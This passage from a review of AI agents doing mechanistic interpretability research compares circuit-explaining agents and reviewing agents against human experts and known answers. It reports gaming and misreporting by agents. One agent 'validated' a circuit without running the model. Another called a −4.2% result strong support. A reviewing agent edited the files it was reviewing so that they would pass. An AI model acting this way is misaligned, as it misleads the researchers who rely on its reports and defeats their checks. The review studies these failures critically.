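Accuracy hardly changed at lower noise levels but fell substantially above α = 0.7. The agent must therefore have used the results, because noise would not affect an agent that only recited what it remembered. The good scores at lower noise levels could come from memory. They could also come from the results, because if the shuffle moves the weight to a different word in each sentence, "Mary" and the other recipients still stand out across many sentences.

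The test doesn't show how well the agent would do if it had never read about the circuit. The agent was instructed to rely only on experimental results, so it might follow bad data even when it remembers the right answer. With good data, memory could still help it choose between hypotheses. An unpublished circuit would be a cleaner test.

### Swapping heads instead of asking people

Haklay and colleagues also proposed a measure that needs no human labels. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should hardly affect the model. A head's weights have two parts, one that determines where it attends and one that determines what it copies from there. The researchers swap each part separately and measure how much the model's predictions change:

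distance = ½ · (change from swapping where they attend + change from swapping what they copy)

Each change is a Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero when the predictions stay the same. The silhouette score, familiar from ADAG's clusters, then shows how well a grouping fits these distances. For one head, let a be the average distance to the other heads in its group and b the average distance to the nearest other group:

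score = (b − a) / (the larger of a and b)

With a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, the score is 0.5. The table gives averages over all heads and leaves out the circuit for the years of a war.

| Circuit | Random groups | Published groups | Agent | Single pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| Indirect objects, Pythia-160m | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
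| Colours of objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Objects in boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

The published groups are clearly better than random ones, and usually better than the agent's. This is also true of the circuit with the disputed value fetchers, so people may have grouped those heads sensibly but described them badly. Groupings with higher scores tended to agree more with the published ones in four of the five circuits, but there was almost no relation in Pythia-160m.

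However, the measure tests only the grouping and, like faithfulness, does not test the labels. Two heads that contribute little can also seem similar, whatever each one does, because swapping them changes little. Haklay and colleagues present the measure as a proof of concept.

### Small models with known answers

In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) dealt with memorisation and disputed labels by using models whose algorithms they knew. They used 84 of the small transformers in *InterpBench*, leaving out the two that identify indirect objects. They described the role of each of the 163 circuit components using the programs the models had been trained to follow.

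Their agent, HyVE (Hypothesize, Validate, Explain), is also given the circuit instead of finding it. One model they tested it on computes the share of letters so far that are "x". HyVE observed that an MLP's output was very different for "x" than for other letters, and hypothesised that the MLP detects "x". To test this, it replaced the MLP's output at an "x" with its output at another letter, and the model behaved almost exactly as if the letter had changed. If an experiment refutes a hypothesis, HyVE can try again, up to three times per component.

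Khan and colleagues ran HyVE with four language models. They scored the category of each component, such as "detects a property" or "combines several signals", the description of its role, and the description of the whole task:

| Language model | Categories right | Description score (0–1) | Tasks right | Code that ran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% |
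| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% |
| Qwen 3 Coder 30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% |

The high scores for categories and tasks are less impressive than they seem. Of the five categories, three apply only to MLPs and two only to attention heads. Always choosing the most common category for each type would be right for 104 of the 163 components, or 64%. HyVE also sees examples of the model's inputs and outputs, so it may be able to guess the task without studying the circuit. The description score is the best measure of whether HyVE understood the components, and none of the language models scored above 0.59.

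### Where the agents fail

The three stronger models rarely went wrong in forming a hypothesis. In a sample of 17 components, people judged that each model's hypothesis followed fully from its observations in 16 cases. The problems came mostly when the agents tested their hypotheses. GPT-5.4 wrote the best plans for experiments, but nearly half of its code failed. Claude's code almost always ran, but its plans were weaker. (The human raters often disagreed about the plans, so their ranking is less certain.)

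One typical weak plan was meant to test the head that averages over all earlier letters to get the share of "x". HyVE's hypothesis, which was wrong, was that the head attends mainly to the "x"s. It proposed to ablate the head and check whether the output got worse. This tests whether the head matters, but it can't show that the hypothesis is wrong, because the output would get worse in either case.

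When Khan and colleagues removed the testing stage, the share of tasks HyVE described correctly fell by 1–14 percentage points, depending on the language model. Testing therefore helps, but an untested first guess often scores well.

An agent left to plan its own work may skip the testing. Khan and colleagues gave 31 of the circuits to Claude Code, a general-purpose agent running the same Claude model as HyVE. Claude Code described the tasks as well as HyVE did, but ran a causal experiment in only 15 cases. In 12 others it relied on observation alone, and in the remaining four it worked out the task from the examples without loading the model being studied.

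The researchers also tried HyVE on a circuit that adds three numbers in Llama 3 8B, a normally trained language model. The ten components they tested included four that looked important but had little effect when ablated. Claude described eight of the ten correctly and two partly correctly, and GPT-5.4 got six right and three partly right. Gemini, which had been best at describing the tasks of the small models, got one right and seven wrong. It often treated a component as a cause of the answer because the component's output resembled the answer under the logit lens.

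Claude's work on head 16.1 shows how the loop can improve an interpretation. The head attends to the third number, so Claude first guessed that it was the main route for that number. Ablating the head made no difference. Claude then proposed that the head was a backup and ablated it together with two others that carry the third number. Accuracy fell further than when only those two were ablated, as expected if the head was a backup. If Claude had only looked over the attention patterns once, it would probably have kept its first hypothesis.

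None of these circuits performs a linguistic task. The small models mostly count, sort or compare symbols, and a program specifies what each component should do. No such program exists for the neurons in Pythia-1b's agreement circuit.

### Asking a question of a graph

*Circuit Oracle* (2026) gives agents an attribution graph and a question in ordinary language, which they answer by following the graph's connections over several steps. One such question is whether a prediction depends on spurious features, which are clues that happen to accompany the right answer but aren't a good reason for it. In circuits of probes, the agents detected spurious features at least as well as a purpose-built method that did not use the graph.

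A linguist could ask similar questions about agreement, such as whether "are" depends on the number of the subject or on another noun nearby. However, the comparison was with another automatic method, so it doesn't show whether the agents read a graph as well as an expert.

### Agents that check other agents

Chenhao Tan of the University of Chicago argued in a talk, *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), that the bottleneck had moved from running experiments to reviewing and trusting the agents that run them. He described an agent that had "validated" a circuit without running the model, by checking that each component was on the agent's own list of components.

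Tan's group then built an agent to review such work. It reads a project's report, reruns the code and checks whether the findings hold in new cases. Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, tested the reviewer on 30 interpretability projects, ten done by people and 20 by agents. Half of the agents' projects aimed to replicate published findings, and the rest aimed to answer open questions, such as which circuits are related to sarcasm.

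The most worrying example is a replication of the indirect-object circuit. The proposed circuit kept −4.2% of the model's performance, meaning that on average it slightly preferred the wrong name. The agent still reported that the result "strongly supports" the hypothesis. Bai and colleagues suspect it was repeating published work from memory. In another project, on unanswerable questions, ablating the supposed circuit did less damage than ablating random components (0.73 times as much).

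The reviewing agent found 67 of the 87 problems that people found, plus 51 that they had missed. It usually reviewed a project done by an agent in less than half an hour, while people averaged 2.2 hours per project across all the projects. When the agent didn't run the code, its agreement with the human reviewers fell from over 80% to about 45%. The agent also found missing or broken code in the projects done by people.

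But only one person reviewed each project, so some of the 51 extra problems might have been obvious to a second reader. One of the 20 problems that only people found was a misleading average. An agent had reported a neuron's effect on a whole set of tasks using the result from translation alone. In early runs, the reviewing agent sometimes edited the files it was reviewing so that it could pass them. Bai and colleagues mostly fixed this with stricter instructions, but it means somebody has to check the reviewing agent too.

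### Has an agent found a new linguistic circuit?

The closest case is the system described in *Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026). Once a person has described a topic, agents built on Claude Opus 4.7 propose hypotheses, run experiments and check the results. The system studied how models handle sentences that attribute a false belief to someone. If the prompt says James believes that the 2026 World Cup final is in Los Angeles, the model should answer "New Jersey" when asked where the final is, but "Los Angeles" when asked where James believes it is.

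In Pythia-1b, the system found that head 4.1 mattered most for questions about James's belief. Setting it to zero reduced accuracy on these questions from 86% to 34%, while accuracy on the factual questions was still 71%. Setting three other heads to zero reduced accuracy on the factual questions from 78% to 21% but raised accuracy on the belief questions to 100%. The model's predictions on ordinary text hardly changed in either case, and ablating random heads had little effect.

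This is good evidence that the two kinds of question depend on different heads, but weaker evidence that the heads represent beliefs. Head 4.1 might help the model repeat an answer that appears in the prompt, while the other three promote the answer it learned in training. Testing a prompt that mentions Los Angeles without attributing a belief to anyone would help to separate these explanations. The study also identifies important heads without tracing how information moves between them, and it concerns the use of knowledge more than grammar. It therefore falls short of finding a new linguistic circuit, though an agent did much of the work from hypothesis to experiment.

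The system also did well on more routine work. It designed experiments to test the main claims of 16 recent interpretability papers, without seeing the papers or their code. Human experts gave it 83% for experimental design and 92% for execution. Wang, Fang and colleagues still recommend that people set the goals and the criteria for success.

### Are people necessary, or only the best yardstick available?

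These results may mean that agents still need people, which is roughly the view of Barez and colleagues. They propose that programs find, rank, describe and test the parts of a circuit, while people decide what to study, check some of the descriptions, investigate the failures and interpret the findings. They worry especially about repeated errors, because a language model that gets a point of syntax wrong could make the same mistake in every component it labels. They suggest that experts check a random sample of descriptions, perhaps 5%, without knowing which ones the program flagged.

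The failures in the tests support this caution for now, but they are weak evidence that agents will always need such help. Many were coding errors or poorly designed experiments, and newer models have since overtaken the ones the agents used. Another agent caught the worst mistake, the −4.2% result.

On the other reading, agents are judged against people mainly because there is no better standard. The disputed labels support this, because an agent scored on agreement with people will do worse if it notices their mistakes than if it repeats them. Testing agents on models with known answers only partly avoids the problem. Khan and colleagues still had to write the reference descriptions by hand and compare their automatic judges with human ones, and they could do this only because they knew the programs behind the models.

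The second reading seems better supported for describing a component that somebody has already found. A description should predict what the component will do in new cases, and a program can check those predictions against the model without using anyone's label. For the ten subject neurons in Pythia-1b, an agent and a linguist could each write a description and predict the neurons' activity on new words such as "children", as well as what patching the neurons would do to the verb. Yao and colleagues published that circuit only in October 2026, so an agent built on an older model could not have memorised it.

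Such a test would still depend on the choice of new cases. People found the main failure of the Pythia-1b circuit only because they added an adverb before the verb. Encouragingly, the agent that studied head 9.9 varied the verbs, the order of the names and the number of people without being told which changes to make. But those changes suit a task with two names, and nobody has yet tested whether an agent would think to add an adverb.
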